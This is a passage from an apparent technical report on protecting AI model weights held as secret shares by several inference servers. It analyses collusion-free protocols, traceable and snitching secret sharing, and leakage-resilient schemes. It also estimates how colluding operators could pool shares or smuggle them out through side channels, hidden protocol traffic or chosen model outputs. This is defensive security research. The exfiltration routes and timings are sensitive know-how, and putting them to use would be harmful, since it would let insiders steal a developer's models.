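The theorems assume that the parties are isolated, but someone has to enforce that isolation. Alwen and colleagues describe how the Maccabi Health Fund, a large Israeli health insurer, did this in an auction among several insurance companies. The organisers searched the bidders for mobile phones and other wireless devices, then seated them in separate rooms at the fund's offices. In each round, an auctioneer went from room to room, told the bidders the results of the previous round and collected their next bids. Alwen and colleagues suggest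 that a server could have replaced the auctioneer. With their protocol, the bidders would not have had to trust the server with their bids, but the fund would still have needed the separate rooms and the search for phones.

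## Why these guarantees do not stop servers from pooling weight shares

The Maccabi Health Fund had to keep its bidders apart only until the auction ended. Servers that hold shares of model weights may keep them for years, and their operators can talk to each other whenever they like. A protocol can be collusion-free or collusion-preserving even if the servers later pool their shares, because both definitions compare the protocol with an ideal world in which the servers could also pool them.

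Lepinski et al. and Alwen et al. wrote about games and auctions, not model weights, so the following argument is a deduction from their definitions rather than one of their results. It has two cases, depending on whether the servers already have their shares when the protocol starts.

### If the servers already have their shares

Suppose a developer split a weight of 42 into 17 and 25 last week and gave one share to each of two servers. A client now sends a prompt, and the servers run a protocol that takes the prompt and both shares as inputs and gives the client an answer.

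In the ideal world, server 1 gives its share, 17, to the trusted party, and server 2 gives its share, 25. The trusted party adds the shares, runs the model and sends the answer to the client. But both servers still have their shares on disk. After the run, server 1 can send 17 to server 2, which adds 25 and gets the weight, 42.

A perfect protocol leaves the servers in this position. Server 1's simulator receives server 1's input, so it can write 17 in its record, and server 2's simulator can likewise write 25. The real servers' records contain the same numbers. The two worlds match, so the protocol is collusion-free, yet anyone who has both records can work out the weight. The proof is still correct, because the protocol doesn't let the servers do anything with their shares that they couldn't already do.

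Lepinski and colleagues allow corrupt players to share information after a game, but hold the designer responsible for ensuring that this cannot undermine the protocol's privacy guarantee. That guarantee covers only what stays secret in the ideal world, and here the servers hold both shares even in the ideal world.

### If the protocol hands out the shares

A designer could choose a stricter ideal functionality, in which the trusted party gets 42 directly from the developer and tells the servers nothing. The servers would then have nothing to pool in the ideal world, so a protocol that matched this functionality would hide the weights even from colluding servers.

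However, a protocol that gives the two servers shares of the weight cannot match it, because the simulators cannot invent matching shares, a problem that Laud and Pankova found with threshold sharing. In the real world, the servers' shares, here 17 and 25, always add up to the developer's weight. If the developer picked the weight at random from 0 to 99, the simulators' shares would add up to it once in 100 runs. With ten such weights, they would match all ten once in 10^20 runs.

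Letting the simulators communicate would not help, because neither has any information about the weight. An ordinary security proof avoids this problem by limiting the number of corrupted servers, but the 2009 definition by Alwen and colleagues has no such limit. A designer could add one, as Laud and Pankova did with their coalitions, but the guarantee would then no longer cover pooling.

The same reasoning applies to any number of servers and any sharing scheme. Let *C* be a qualified set, *w* the weights, and rec the procedure that recovers the weights from the shares. In the real world,

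rec(view_C) = *w*.

If the protocol matches some ideal functionality *F*, then rec must also recover *w* from the simulators' records, since otherwise running rec would distinguish the two worlds. The simulators have only their parties' inputs and what they receive from *F*, so the servers in *C* must have enough information to work out the weights in the ideal world too.

For example, a protocol can match a functionality that gives the share 17 to one server and the share 25 to the other, but then the servers also hold the shares in the ideal world. For the argument not to apply, a design has to ensure that the servers never jointly hold a qualified set of shares, for instance by leaving one share with the mediator.

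### If the servers can communicate outside the protocol

Collusion preservation is a stronger guarantee, but it does not change this conclusion. Suppose the environment carries the number 17 from attacker 1 to attacker 2, who adds 25 and outputs 42. In the ideal world, the environment carries the same number between the simulators, and simulator 2 also outputs 42, so the two worlds match again.

The 2012 definition by Alwen and colleagues requires only that the protocol add nothing to the *c* bits that the environment carries. If *c* is at least the size of a share, the servers can pool their shares without help from the protocol.

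Data centres can exchange shares of a language model quickly, even though the shares are large. Dong and colleagues' system uses 64 bits for each weight in a piece, so one piece of a model with seven billion parameters is about 56 gigabytes. Each of the three servers lacks only one piece, and either of the others could send it in seven and a half minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second line. The guarantee matters more when the outside channel is too small to carry a share, but cloud companies have much larger channels.

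### Why weights need longer protection than poker hands

Two poker players who compare their cards an hour after the last hand cannot change who won, so they need to be kept apart only during the game.

Model weights can be worth stealing for months or years. The servers keep their shares between queries and could pool them with a few minutes of contact at any time in that period. The developer can tell the servers to delete their shares when the contract ends, but it cannot check whether they kept copies.

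Refreshing the shares does not stop servers from pooling them. The developer could add 30 to one share and subtract 30 from the other, which turns 17 and 25 into 47 and 95 modulo 100. A thief who stole 17 before the change and 95 after it would get 12 instead of 42. But two servers that kept their old shares could still add 17 and 25 to get 42.

In *Robust Secret Sharing Schemes Against Local Adversaries*, Bishop and Pastro use a short period of isolation to recover the correct secret even if almost half of the shareholders submit false shares. Corrupt shareholders cannot communicate between receiving their shares and submitting them to recover the secret, but they can plan together beforehand and exchange information afterwards.

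The dealer gives each share a tag that only someone with a secret key could compute. All the tags use the same key, which the dealer hides in a table of bits with one row for each shareholder. Each column is all zeros or all ones if the corresponding bit of the key is 1, and random if that bit is 0. A single row looks random, but several honest rows together reveal the key.

Corrupt shareholders could compare their rows to find the key and forge tags, but they cannot talk until the recovery is over, when a forged tag is useless. Because the key needs protection only until then, Bishop and Pastro could make the shares smaller than in earlier efficient schemes, where share size grew with the number of shareholders.

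Bishop and Pastro still require that the corrupt shareholders' combined shares reveal nothing about the secret, because those shareholders can talk after the protocol ends. Isolation during the protocol allowed smaller shares, but the scheme still had to protect against the pooling of just as many shares. Model weights also need protection that lasts after the protocol ends.

### Using the model without rebuilding it

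A qualified set of servers can also misuse the weights without recovering them, by running the model on queries that nobody authorised. A corrupt server could split its own prompt into shares, as a client does, and send them to the other servers. The servers would run the usual protocol and send their shares of the answer back to it. All the messages would look normal, and no server would learn the others' weight shares.

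*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues) describes the same danger in cryptocurrency wallets that split a signing key among several servers. The servers can use their shares to reconstruct the key or to sign transactions the owner never approved, and the owner can lose the money either way.

Running a model on shares is so slow that colluders who trust each other would do better to reconstruct it from their shares and run it normally. Joint inference suits colluders who do not trust each other. Each needs the others for every query, so none can take the model and leave, and they can share the profits.

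A developer could choose an ideal functionality that answers only queries the developer has signed. Honest servers would then reject any other query. But a qualified set of servers could use the same shares in a different protocol that skips this check, and send the messages for that protocol over an outside channel. The original protocol's guarantee does not cover that computation.

### Strangers, random assignment and isolated machines

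Collusion-free protocols are still useful when the parties have no other way to communicate, which may be the case in the large systems with randomly chosen participants that Alwen and colleagues had in mind.

Hidden channels are a serious concern in inference because the servers exchange so much data, about 1.8 gigabytes per token in Dong and colleagues' system. If two corrupt servers could hide data in 1% of that traffic, one could send the other a 56-gigabyte piece while the system produced about 3,100 tokens, or a few pages of text. This would take about six days at the measured speed. A collusion-free protocol would close this channel, which would be a real improvement if the servers had no other way to communicate secretly.

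One way to prevent pooling might be to use servers that do not know about each other. A mediator can help keep them unaware of each other, because each server communicates only with the mediator and does not need the others' network addresses. But Alwen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can prevent parties who already know about each other from communicating in advance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Dong and colleagues suggest as hosts, already know about each other.

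Smaller hosts could pool their shares through a buyer. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, describes a hypothetical collector called Trudy who advertises on the internet that she will pay $100 for each share of someone's secret. The servers only need to see the advertisement and do not have to know who else holds a share.

Random assignment protects against groups that formed beforehand. Suppose a developer picks three servers from a pool of 100, ten of which secretly work together. With additive sharing, the colluders need all three places, which they get about once in 1,350 assignments. With replicated sharing, they need only two, which they get about once in 39.

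These odds may be acceptable for a secret that matters for only one run. But the weights stay the same across runs, so each time a developer picks new servers, the colluders get another chance, and they need to succeed only once. With replicated sharing, their chance of success over 100 assignments is about 93%. Even if the developer picks servers only once, those servers can still answer Trudy's advertisement later.

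A collusion-free protocol is most useful when the servers are physically isolated. If each server is in a locked room and its only cable leads to the mediator, the protocol's messages are the main way left for the servers to communicate. But someone has to guard the rooms for as long as the servers hold shares, stop the operators from copying the disks, and destroy the disks afterwards. A developer that rents servers from three cloud companies cannot search their staff the way the Maccabi Health Fund could search its bidders for phones.

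### Tracing a server that sells its share

A developer that cannot prevent pooling might still be able to prove that it happened and hold the servers responsible. Ordinary secret sharing does not make this possible. If the developer found one of its shares in Trudy's possession, the server that held the share could reply that the developer also knew it and might have given it to her. Goyal and colleagues add that Trudy could have each server disguise its share before handing it over, for example by encrypting it so that only her reconstruction program can read it.

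Their solution, published in 2021, is traceable secret sharing. Each server's share has two parts. One contains a secret that only the server knows, which stops the developer from fabricating evidence against an honest server. The other is a share of a secret that only the developer knows, which the developer uses to identify a server that sold its share. For this, the developer also needs Trudy's program, her instructions to the servers and the disguised shares they sent. The developer might get these if Trudy sells them on or the police seize them.

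Boneh, Partap and Rotem made the idea more practical in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024). Their shares are twice as long as the secret, while the length of shares in the original scheme grows with the square of the secret's length. They consider a group that has too few shares to recover the secret and sells a program for recovering it. If the threshold is three, for instance, two servers could sell a program that needs one more share. The developer can trace the sellers by running the program on inputs the developer chooses, without knowing how they built it.

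*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) then showed that sellers can easily build programs that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes. It also proposed stronger definitions and new schemes that meet them. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proved an impossibility result for programs that can remember earlier queries.

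Tracing works only if the servers give an outsider something that the developer can later examine. But a qualified set of servers can recover the secret on its own, without a buyer or a program for sale. The 2021 paper by Goyal and colleagues acknowledges that traceable secret sharing is meaningless then. It leaves for future work the case where the servers and the collector recover the secret through a multiparty computation.

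If the complete model appeared on the internet, the developer would know that someone had leaked it. With Dong and colleagues' sharing scheme, any two of the three servers could be responsible, and the servers could point out that the developer had the weights too.

Colluding servers could also sell the model's answers instead of their shares. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar limitation in systems that trace pirated decryption keys for encrypted broadcasts. A subscriber can avoid detection by decrypting the broadcast and streaming it anonymously, without giving anyone a key.

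Tracing also extends to servers that compute on a client's private input. These servers hold shares of every intermediate value, and those shares must be traceable too, or the servers could sell them without being identified. But the guaranteed chance of identifying a cheater falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the computation. If a developer treated its weights as the private input, the billions of multiplications needed to generate each token would bring that guaranteed chance close to zero.

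### Making colluders produce evidence

The scheme in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) ensures that when servers collude to recover the secret for themselves, at least one of them gets evidence against another. It can send this evidence to a judge, such as a blockchain program that holds a deposit from every server and confiscates the deposits of servers that cheat.

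A simpler idea is for the dealer, who splits the secret, to sign every share. A server could then expose another by producing that server's signed share. But the colluders could remove the signatures before exchanging their shares. They could also enter the shares into a multiparty computation (MPC) that outputs only the information they want, so that none of them ever sees another's share. Dziembowski and colleagues call this an "MPC attack" and observe that earlier work on collusion-free protocols does not consider it.

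Their own scheme uses a hash function, which turns an input into a short, random-looking string. One computer can calculate millions of hashes per second, but a multiparty computation that hides the input is slower by orders of magnitude. Recovering the secret takes so many hashes that the colluders have to let one machine calculate them alone, which gives that machine the evidence.

When the secret requires all *n* servers, the scheme works as follows:

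1. Each server *i* picks a long random string *X*_i, and the dealer picks a short random string *Y*.
2. The servers and the dealer use a multiparty computation to calculate *Z* = *H*(*X*_1 ⊕ ... ⊕ *X*_n, *Y*), where *H* is the hash function and ⊕ combines strings bit by bit. They send *Z* to the judge. Nobody learns the combined string, *X*.
3. They repeat these two steps many times, say 128, with new random strings each time.
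4. The dealer makes a key from one bit of each *Y*, encrypts the secret with it and sends the result to the servers.

To recover the secret, the servers combine their strings to get each *X*, and one of them tries different values of *Y* until the hash matches *Z*. Any matching pair (*X*, *Y*) is evidence that the servers combined their strings, and the judge can check it with a single hash. The dealer cannot frame an honest server this way, because the dealer does not know that server's *X*_i.

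Suppose the colluders could calculate about a million (2^20) hashes in a multiparty computation. With 128 repetitions, the scheme would use a 17-bit *Y*, which has 131,072 possible values. A server would have to try about half of them in each repetition, or 8.4 million hashes in total. One machine could do this in seconds, but that is eight times as many hashes as the colluders could calculate jointly. The honest servers have to calculate only 128 hashes jointly, when they first share the secret.

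The scheme only works if the colluders do not fully trust each other. If one company controls a qualified set, it can recover the secret without involving anyone who might report it, and Dziembowski and colleagues accept that security is impossible in this case. The colluders can also choose one server to do all the hashing, and then only that server can report the others.

Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme to also work against colluders who do not trust each other but can use a trusted third party, such as a program on a blockchain. The honest servers also no longer have to calculate hashes jointly. The new scheme still assumes that no large coalition has members who trust each other.

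The scheme by Gong, Kate and colleagues instead rewards the first colluder to report and fines the others, however they colluded. But *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proved that whistleblowing schemes cannot be unconditionally secure if colluders can penalise informers.

### Why snitching does not work for a model in use

Dziembowski and colleagues designed their scheme for secrets that servers store for a while and then reveal, such as sealed bids, votes and embargoed documents. Once the servers have legitimately recovered the secret, a matching pair no longer proves that anyone cheated.

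The scheme is a poor fit for model weights because it deters collusion by making the secret hard to use in a multiparty computation, and the honest servers need to use the weights in such a computation for every query. Weights may suit the scheme better in other ways, since the servers are never supposed to recover them and the evidence would not expire.

Suppose the developer encrypts the weights with a key that takes 8.4 million hashes to find. The honest servers must also find the key before they can run the model. If they find it jointly, they face the same slow computation as the colluders. If they let one machine find it, that machine can read the weights.

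If the developer also gave the servers ordinary shares of the weights so they could answer queries immediately, colluders could pool those shares or run the model on their own queries. Neither would require them to calculate any of the hashes, so neither would produce evidence.

Adding slow hashes to the inference protocol would not help either, because honest and colluding servers would do the same work for each query. In the original scheme, honest servers have an advantage because they can eventually let one machine recover the secret openly, while colluders who do this risk being reported. Servers that run a model on shares are never allowed to let one machine recover the weights.

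Snitching could still protect a backup. The developer could store an encrypted copy of the weights and split the decryption key among servers that do not run the model. If the developer lost its copy, the servers could send it their shares of the key, and it could reconstruct the key on its own machine. Until then, any server that helped to recover the key would risk a report from its accomplices. But the servers that run the model would hold ordinary shares of the same weights, which they could pool without using the backup.

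## How much a limited outside channel can leak

Two data centres can exchange a share of a language model in minutes or hours over a fast connection. A developer might be able to limit the servers to a much slower outside channel, for example by keeping them in a guarded building where an operator can signal only by varying a machine's power use. The operators could still collude, but only as fast as that channel allows.

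### A limit on what the servers can learn

Suppose the developer has split a weight of 42 into 17 and 25 modulo 100. Server 1 sends server 2 one bit, which is 0 because server 1's share is below 50. Server 2 adds its own share of 25 and concludes that the weight is between 25 and 74. The bit has cut the possibilities from 100 to 50, and no other one-bit message does better on average.

To generalise this, let *W* be all the weights, *S* server 2's share, and *T* everything that reaches server 2 from server 1. Suppose *T* can carry at most *c* bits, meaning that it has at most 2^*c* possible values. (Silence and timing count as part of the message.) Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Then

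*I*(*W*; *S*, *T*) = *I*(*W*; *S*) + *I*(*W*; *T* | *S*) ≤ 0 + *c*.

The term *I*(*W*; *S*) is zero because one additive share reveals nothing about the weights. The term *I*(*W*; *T* | *S*) is the information about the weights that the messages add for someone who already has *S*, and it cannot exceed *c* bits.

The same bound holds for a coalition that is one share short of the threshold, even if its members pool everything they have. In this case, *S* is all of their shares, which together still reveal nothing about the weights, and *c* is the total number of bits the coalition receives from other servers.

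Chandran, Kanukurthi and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Extractors and their Application to Leakage Resilient Secret Sharing*, use a similar limit on guessing in their proofs. Receiving *c* bits multiplies the average chance of guessing the weights by at most 2^*c*. For ten random weights between 0 and 99, the chance starts at one in 10^20. After 30 bits, it is at most about one in 93 billion.

All these limits count messages hidden in the protocol as well as those sent over the outside channel. If the protocol is collusion-preserving in the sense of Alwen and colleagues, it adds no capacity, and *c* is just the capacity of the outside channel. A protocol that is only collusion-free may add much more capacity.

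The zero in the formula holds only if the shares are truly random. To save storage, a developer might generate server 1's share from a 128-bit seed and give server 2 the difference between the weights and that share. Server 1 could then leak the whole model to server 2 by sending the seed, which takes 13 milliseconds at 10 kilobits per second.

The bound also doesn't count what leaks through the model's answers. Anyone who can query the model, including a server's operator acting as a client, learns something about its weights and can train another model to imitate it.

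The bound also doesn't show which *c* bits would be most useful to the colluders. Server 1's share consists of random numbers, so the server can't tell which weights are large. But it knows where each weight belongs in the network, so it could start with the most important layers. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the colluders would need only the changes to the weights, which may take far fewer bits.

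### How long a transfer takes

Take a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters. At 64 bits per parameter, each share is 8 terabytes.

Colluding servers can send each other less data if they know roughly how large the weights are. Suppose shares are added modulo 100, Server 1 holds 61, Server 2 holds 46, and both know that the weight is between 0 and 9. Server 1 sends only its last digit, 1. Server 2 adds its own last digit, 6, and gets the weight, 7.

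Dong and colleagues' system scales each weight by 2^18, so if all the weights are between −2 and 2, the last 20 bits of each share are enough to recover them exactly. The top four of those 20 bits narrow each weight to a sixteenth of that range. Developers often round weights to about four bits to save memory, and the models usually still work well. If four bits are enough, server 1 has to send only 0.5 terabytes.

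| Speed of the outside channel | 8 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 18 hours | 67 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 2 years | 46 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 203 years | 13 years |

At 10 kilobits per second, the colluders would still get about 8% of the smaller file each year. To keep this below 1%, the developer would have to limit the channel to about 1,300 bits per second. Refreshing the shares would not force the colluders to start over, because the servers could finish sending the old shares.

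The limit must cover physical objects too. Half a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

### Why a cap on total traffic would stop the service

The servers also need a fast connection to run the model, and they soon send more data over it than a share contains. Ma and colleagues found that each server sent 0.777 gigabytes while GPT-2 processed 128 tokens, or about 6 megabytes per token. That version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, so a 64-bit share of it would be about 1 gigabyte. Each server sends that much while processing about 163 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. If four bits per weight are enough, the traffic for about ten tokens could hold the share.

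The weights are public in these measurements, and hiding them would add traffic. Dong and colleagues' system does hide them, and its traffic for LLaMA-7B exceeds 56 gigabytes, the size of one piece of the weights, after about 31 generated tokens.

The ratio improves for larger models because traffic grows with the number of activations, while the size of a share grows with the number of weights. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the activations but roughly quadruples the weights. Ma and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. BERT-large has 2.67 times as many activations per token as BERT-base, and its servers send 2.67 times as much data.

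Nobody has published such a measurement for a trillion-parameter model, but the GPT-2 figure allows a rough estimate. GPT-2 has 12 layers, each 768 activations wide. A model with 128 layers, each 25,600 activations wide, would have about a trillion parameters, and each server would send about 2.2 gigabytes per token. At that rate, a server would send 0.5 terabytes in about 230 tokens and 8 terabytes in about 3,700.

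A cap on total traffic therefore cannot protect the shares. If the developer let each server send only 5 gigabytes, 1% of the smaller file, the model would stop after two tokens. The developer has to filter the content of the messages instead, for example with a mediator that re-randomizes them.

A good filter leaves a corrupt server very little capacity to leak data. In the mediated protocol of 2009, the server can signal only one bit per computation, by choosing whether to quit. At a million queries a day, sending 0.5 terabytes this way would take about 11,000 years, and about half the queries would fail.

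### Parties that are isolated for a short time

*Universally Composable Multiparty Computation with Partially Isolated Parties* (Damgård, Nielsen and Wichs, 2009) studies limited channels for a different purpose. It assumes that one party, Alice, can partially isolate another, Bob, for a brief period. During that period, Bob can exchange at most ℓ bits in each direction with anyone but Alice, while Alice can communicate freely. For example, Bob might bring his laptop to an office where Alice has blocked all the fast connections.

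In the formal model, an ideal functionality runs Bob's program and lets Alice interact with it. The functionality counts the secret bits that enter and leave and blocks any message that would exceed the limit.

The parties need this isolation only to register their keys. Bob has to prove to Alice that he knows the secret key for his public key. Without isolation, he could forward her questions to an accomplice who knows the key and relay the answers. If the proof is much longer than ℓ bits, he cannot forward all of it.

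The same team had built suitable proofs in *Isolated Proofs of Knowledge and Isolated Zero Knowledge* (2008). These work for any ℓ chosen in advance, but a larger ℓ requires more communication.

After registration, the parties can communicate without restriction. Damgård and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the parties can then securely compute any function computable in polynomial time, even if any number of them are corrupt. Parties can register with an authority instead of with each other if each party trusts at least one authority.

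This works because Bob gains nothing by talking after the proof is over. When Alice releases him, he gets back the full state of his program and can share it with anyone. A server could likewise send its share once its isolation ended, so isolating it briefly would not protect the weights.

The team suggests limiting a device's power, among other measures, to enforce isolation. A smart card may be too small to have its own power supply, so Alice can control how much energy it gets. The team cites a study in which sending one bit by radio took as much energy as 1,000 operations on 32-bit numbers.

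A power limit would not isolate a server that runs a large model. Processing one token with a trillion-parameter model takes about a trillion multiplications. By the smart-card ratio, the same energy could transmit a billion bits, so the energy for 4,000 tokens could send 0.5 terabytes.

### Shares that withstand a limited conversation

With additive sharing, each bit a colluder receives can reveal a full bit of the model. Leakage-resilient secret sharing is designed so that the first μ bits reveal almost nothing.

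A simple scheme for two servers hides a single bit. The developer gives each server a long random string of bits. The number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd if the secret is 1 and even if the secret is 0. For instance, if server 1 has 110100 and server 2 has 101001, both have a 1 only in the first position, so the secret is 1.

Suppose server 1 sends its first three bits, 110. Server 2 can count the matches in those positions, but its own string ends in a 1, so server 1's last bit could still change the answer, and server 2 has learned nothing about the secret. It would have learned the secret if its last three bits had all been 0, but this kind of luck becomes extremely unlikely with long strings.

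*Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing Against Colluding Parties* (Kumar, Meka and Sahai, 2019) extended this idea to more holders. In its model, any group of up to *p* holders can meet, look at all their shares and write a message on a public board. Another group, which may include some of the same holders, can then read the board and add to it. The groups can write up to μ bits in total. The scheme is secure if someone who reads the board can hardly distinguish one possible secret from another. The number *p* must be below the threshold, because a group that reached it could reconstruct the secret and write it on the board.

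Ordinary schemes can fail this test even if the holders never meet. Suppose three servers have the additive shares 17, 88 and 37, and each writes on the board whether its share is odd or even. Anyone who reads the board then learns that the secret, 42, is even. With some versions of Shamir's scheme, one bit from each share is enough to reveal the whole secret.

In the basic construction of Kumar and colleagues, each of the *n* holders has a string of *m* bits, and a position counts only if every holder has a 1 there. The secret stays hidden after a conversation of roughly *m*/2^*n* bits, even if all but one of the holders attend every meeting. Each additional holder therefore halves the leakage the scheme can withstand.

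Their general method starts from any ordinary sharing scheme and produces shares of length

old length + *k* (log *n*) (μ + log(1/ε)) 2^O(*p*).

Here *k* is the length of the secret in bits, and ε is the largest difference that the leaked messages may show between two secrets. The term 2^O(*p*) grows exponentially with the size of the groups.

This method is unworkable for model weights because the share size scales with the product of *k* and μ. Suppose the secret is 0.5 terabytes and the developer wants to withstand leakage equal to 1% of it. Then *k* is 4 × 10^12 and μ is 4 × 10^10, so each share would need about 20 billion terabytes, even without the other factors.

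*Bounded Collusion Protocols, Cylinder-Intersection Extractors and Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing* (Kumar, Meka and Zuckerman, 2020) later reduced the overhead's growth from exponential to polynomial for groups of up to about *t*/log *t* holders, where *t* is the threshold.

The argument depends on finding holders who have never met. Ten holders form 45 pairs, and a meeting of three holders includes three of those pairs. After fewer than 15 such meetings, at least one pair has never met. With everyone else's shares held fixed, the whole conversation is no more powerful than a conversation between those two holders, so the limits for two holders apply. The full proof uses larger sets instead of pairs.

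They also built a scheme for holders who form separate groups, each too small to recover the secret. Members of a group can share everything with one another, but messages between groups are limited to μ bits. The secret stays hidden even if all of one group's shares become known afterwards. A coalition that is one share short and has a slow connection to another server fits this case.

In *Extractors and Secret Sharing Against Bounded Collusion Protocols* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Goodman and colleagues showed that when recovery requires every share, groups of up to 99% of the holders can meet, even if the groups overlap. They call a scheme efficient if its running time is polynomial in the number of holders, the length of the secret, μ and log(1/ε). A polynomial running time can still be far too long when the secret has trillions of bits.

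Chandran and colleagues made the shares only a constant factor longer than the secret, provided that the threshold is a fixed fraction of the holders and each leaked message depends on a fixed number of shares. This overhead might be acceptable even for model weights, depending on the constant. But the scheme's protection also requires that no share contribute to more than one leaked message, and two servers could break that condition by exchanging messages for years.

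Some overhead in share size is unavoidable. In *Lower Bounds for Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing*, Nielsen and Simkin (2020) proved a minimum share size for any scheme whose security does not depend on limits to the attacker's computing power. A simpler minimum is that a share must be longer than the messages its holder can send, because otherwise the holder could send the whole share.

These schemes are more practical for a short secret, such as the key to an encrypted backup of the weights. A channel of 10 kilobits per second can carry about 39 gigabytes in a year, so each share of the key would have to be larger than that. For a 128-bit key, the 2019 formula gives about 5 terabytes per share, not counting the factors that depend on *n* and *p*. If those factors were small, the developer could store the shares on ordinary disks.

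Servers that run the model need to compute on shares of the weights as well as store them. Kumar, Meka and Zuckerman left the use of their schemes in leakage-resilient multiparty computation as an open problem. *Short Leakage Resilient and Non-malleable Secret Sharing Schemes* lists such computation as an application of schemes that resist "local" leakage, in which the attacker chooses all its questions in advance and each leaked message depends on only one share. But colluding servers can adapt each message to the previous ones.

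The messages the servers exchange to run the model would also count towards the leakage limit unless a mediator filtered them. At 2.2 gigabytes per token, they would use up a 39-gigabyte limit in about 18 tokens.

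## Mediated designs that could protect weight shares

A developer that wants to stop servers from pooling their shares can cut off every route between the servers, withhold a share they need, or hide the shares from the machines' operators. Isolating the servers and withholding a share are still only proposals for model weights. To hide data from operators, companies do use enclaves, which are sealed parts of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, but they put whole models in them rather than shares.

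### Servers in isolated sites

Suppose the developer uses the replicated sharing of Dong and colleagues, in which each of three servers holds two of the three pieces of every weight. The developer puts each server in its own guarded building, and each building's only data cable leads to the same mediator.

Inference works as in Dong and colleagues' system, except that every message passes through the mediator. The client encrypts the pieces of the prompt for the servers and sends them through the mediator, which also carries the masked numbers that the servers exchange at every layer and the pieces of the answer.

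The mediator has to keep corrupt servers from hiding shares in the masked numbers. For multiplications, a simple filter might be enough. Suppose the three servers have computed 20, 71 and 63, which add up to the product, 54, modulo 100. Each server has to send its number to one neighbour. The mediator draws three random numbers that add up to 0 modulo 100, such as 35, 48 and 17. It adds one of them to each number in transit, so the neighbours receive 55, 19 and 80, and it tells each sender to make the same change to its own copy. The new numbers still add up to 54 modulo 100, but whatever server 1 sent, its neighbour was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 99.

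A mediator that could read all three numbers could add them up and learn the product, so each pair of neighbours needs a shared key to mask its number in transit. The mediator can add to a masked number without reading it.

This filter is a sketch without a security proof, and it does not cover the nonlinear operations. The 2009 compiler by Alwen and colleagues covers every message, but it runs a secure computation between the mediator and a server for each message. That would multiply the running time of a system that already takes minutes per token.

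A corrupt server can also get its share out of the building through the model's answers. It can introduce errors that make the model output tokens the server has chosen, which an accomplice posing as a client can read as a message. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries 17 bits, so sending half a terabyte, enough for a compressed share of a trillion-parameter model, would take about 235 billion tokens. If the service also returned a 64-bit score for every token in the vocabulary, it would take only about 480,000 tokens. A protocol that forces every server to compute correctly, as the 2009 compiler does, prevents this.

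The developer also has to control everything that enters or leaves the buildings by other means. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, list three ways an attacker could reach a protected server: insiders at the data centre, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by a government. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that insecure backups can expose an otherwise well-protected model. Both works are about enclaves, but guarded buildings have the same weak points.

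| What the developer must control | How a share could get out | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | An operator carries out a memory card, or works at two sites | Searches, and separate staff for each site |
| Maintenance | A technician takes away a failed disk or connects a laptop | Supervised repairs, with no storage part leaving intact |
| Storage media | Backups and spare disks contain the share | An inventory of every copy |
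| Provisioning | The machine that splits the weights has every share, and suppliers can tamper with equipment | Splitting at the developer's own site, then destroying leftover copies |
| Deletion | A site keeps a copy after its contract ends | Destroying disks in front of the developer's staff |

The developer has to trust the people who guard the buildings and the people who run the mediator, since a dishonest mediator could pass shares from one server to another. If both groups are reliable, the design has all three properties that Alwen and colleagues proved necessary. The buildings isolate the servers, and the mediator supplies its own randomness and can run a different program for each model.

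But a developer with this much control could keep the whole model in one guarded building and run it at normal speed. Splitting the model helps only if the guards at one site fail, because a thief who breaks into that site gets only random numbers. Most developers would probably do better to spend the money on stronger security for a single building.

### Keeping back a share that the servers need

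The developer can instead make one share mandatory. It splits the weights *W* into two parts,

*W* = *W*_M + *W*_S,

where *W*_M is random. The mediator keeps *W*_M, and the servers get shares of *W*_S.

For a weight of 7, with arithmetic modulo 11, the developer might draw *W*_M = 4, which leaves *W*_S = 3. It then splits *W*_S among three servers using Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two and a random slope of 5. The line is *f*(*x*) = 3 + 5*x*, so the servers receive *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 7.

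Any two servers can work out that *W*_S is 3, and the third adds nothing to that. They now know that the weight is 3 plus the mediator's share. The mediator's share could be any number from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and so could the weight. In general, for every possible weight *w* and all three servers' shares *s*_1, *s*_2 and *s*_3,

Pr[*W* = *w* | *s*_1, *s*_2, *s*_3] = Pr[*W* = *w*].

The mediator alone also learns nothing, because it drew the number 4 at random. Even with one server's help, it cannot find *W*_S. The smallest qualified set is the mediator and two servers.

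The servers can therefore share their shares with each other, by email or through hidden channels, without endangering the weights. Ordinary multiparty computation is enough, without a collusion-free protocol, if its security proof covers a single attacker who controls all the servers. The developer no longer has to assume that the servers will not collude with each other, but it does have to assume that the mediator will not collude with them.

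The developer is a natural choice for the mediator, since it has no motive to steal its own weights. The servers cannot answer queries unless the developer takes part, so it can also count queries, refuse them or shut the service down.

### The developer's work on every query

To run the model, the client splits its prompt between the developer and the servers, and every activation stays split in the same way. Say the activation is 5, of which the developer holds 9 and the servers hold 7, since 9 + 7 is 5 modulo 11. The product of the weight and the activation is

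(4 + 3) × (9 + 7) = 4 × 9 + 3 × 7 + 4 × 7 + 3 × 9 = 112, or 2.

The developer can compute 4 × 9 alone, and the servers can compute 3 × 7 among themselves. The other two products mix the developer's numbers with the servers', so the two sides need a Beaver triple or something similar. Whoever deals the triples could use them to learn the weights, but the developer already knows the weights, so it can be the dealer. But it could also use the triples to read the client's prompt, so a client who wants to hide prompts from the developer would need another dealer.

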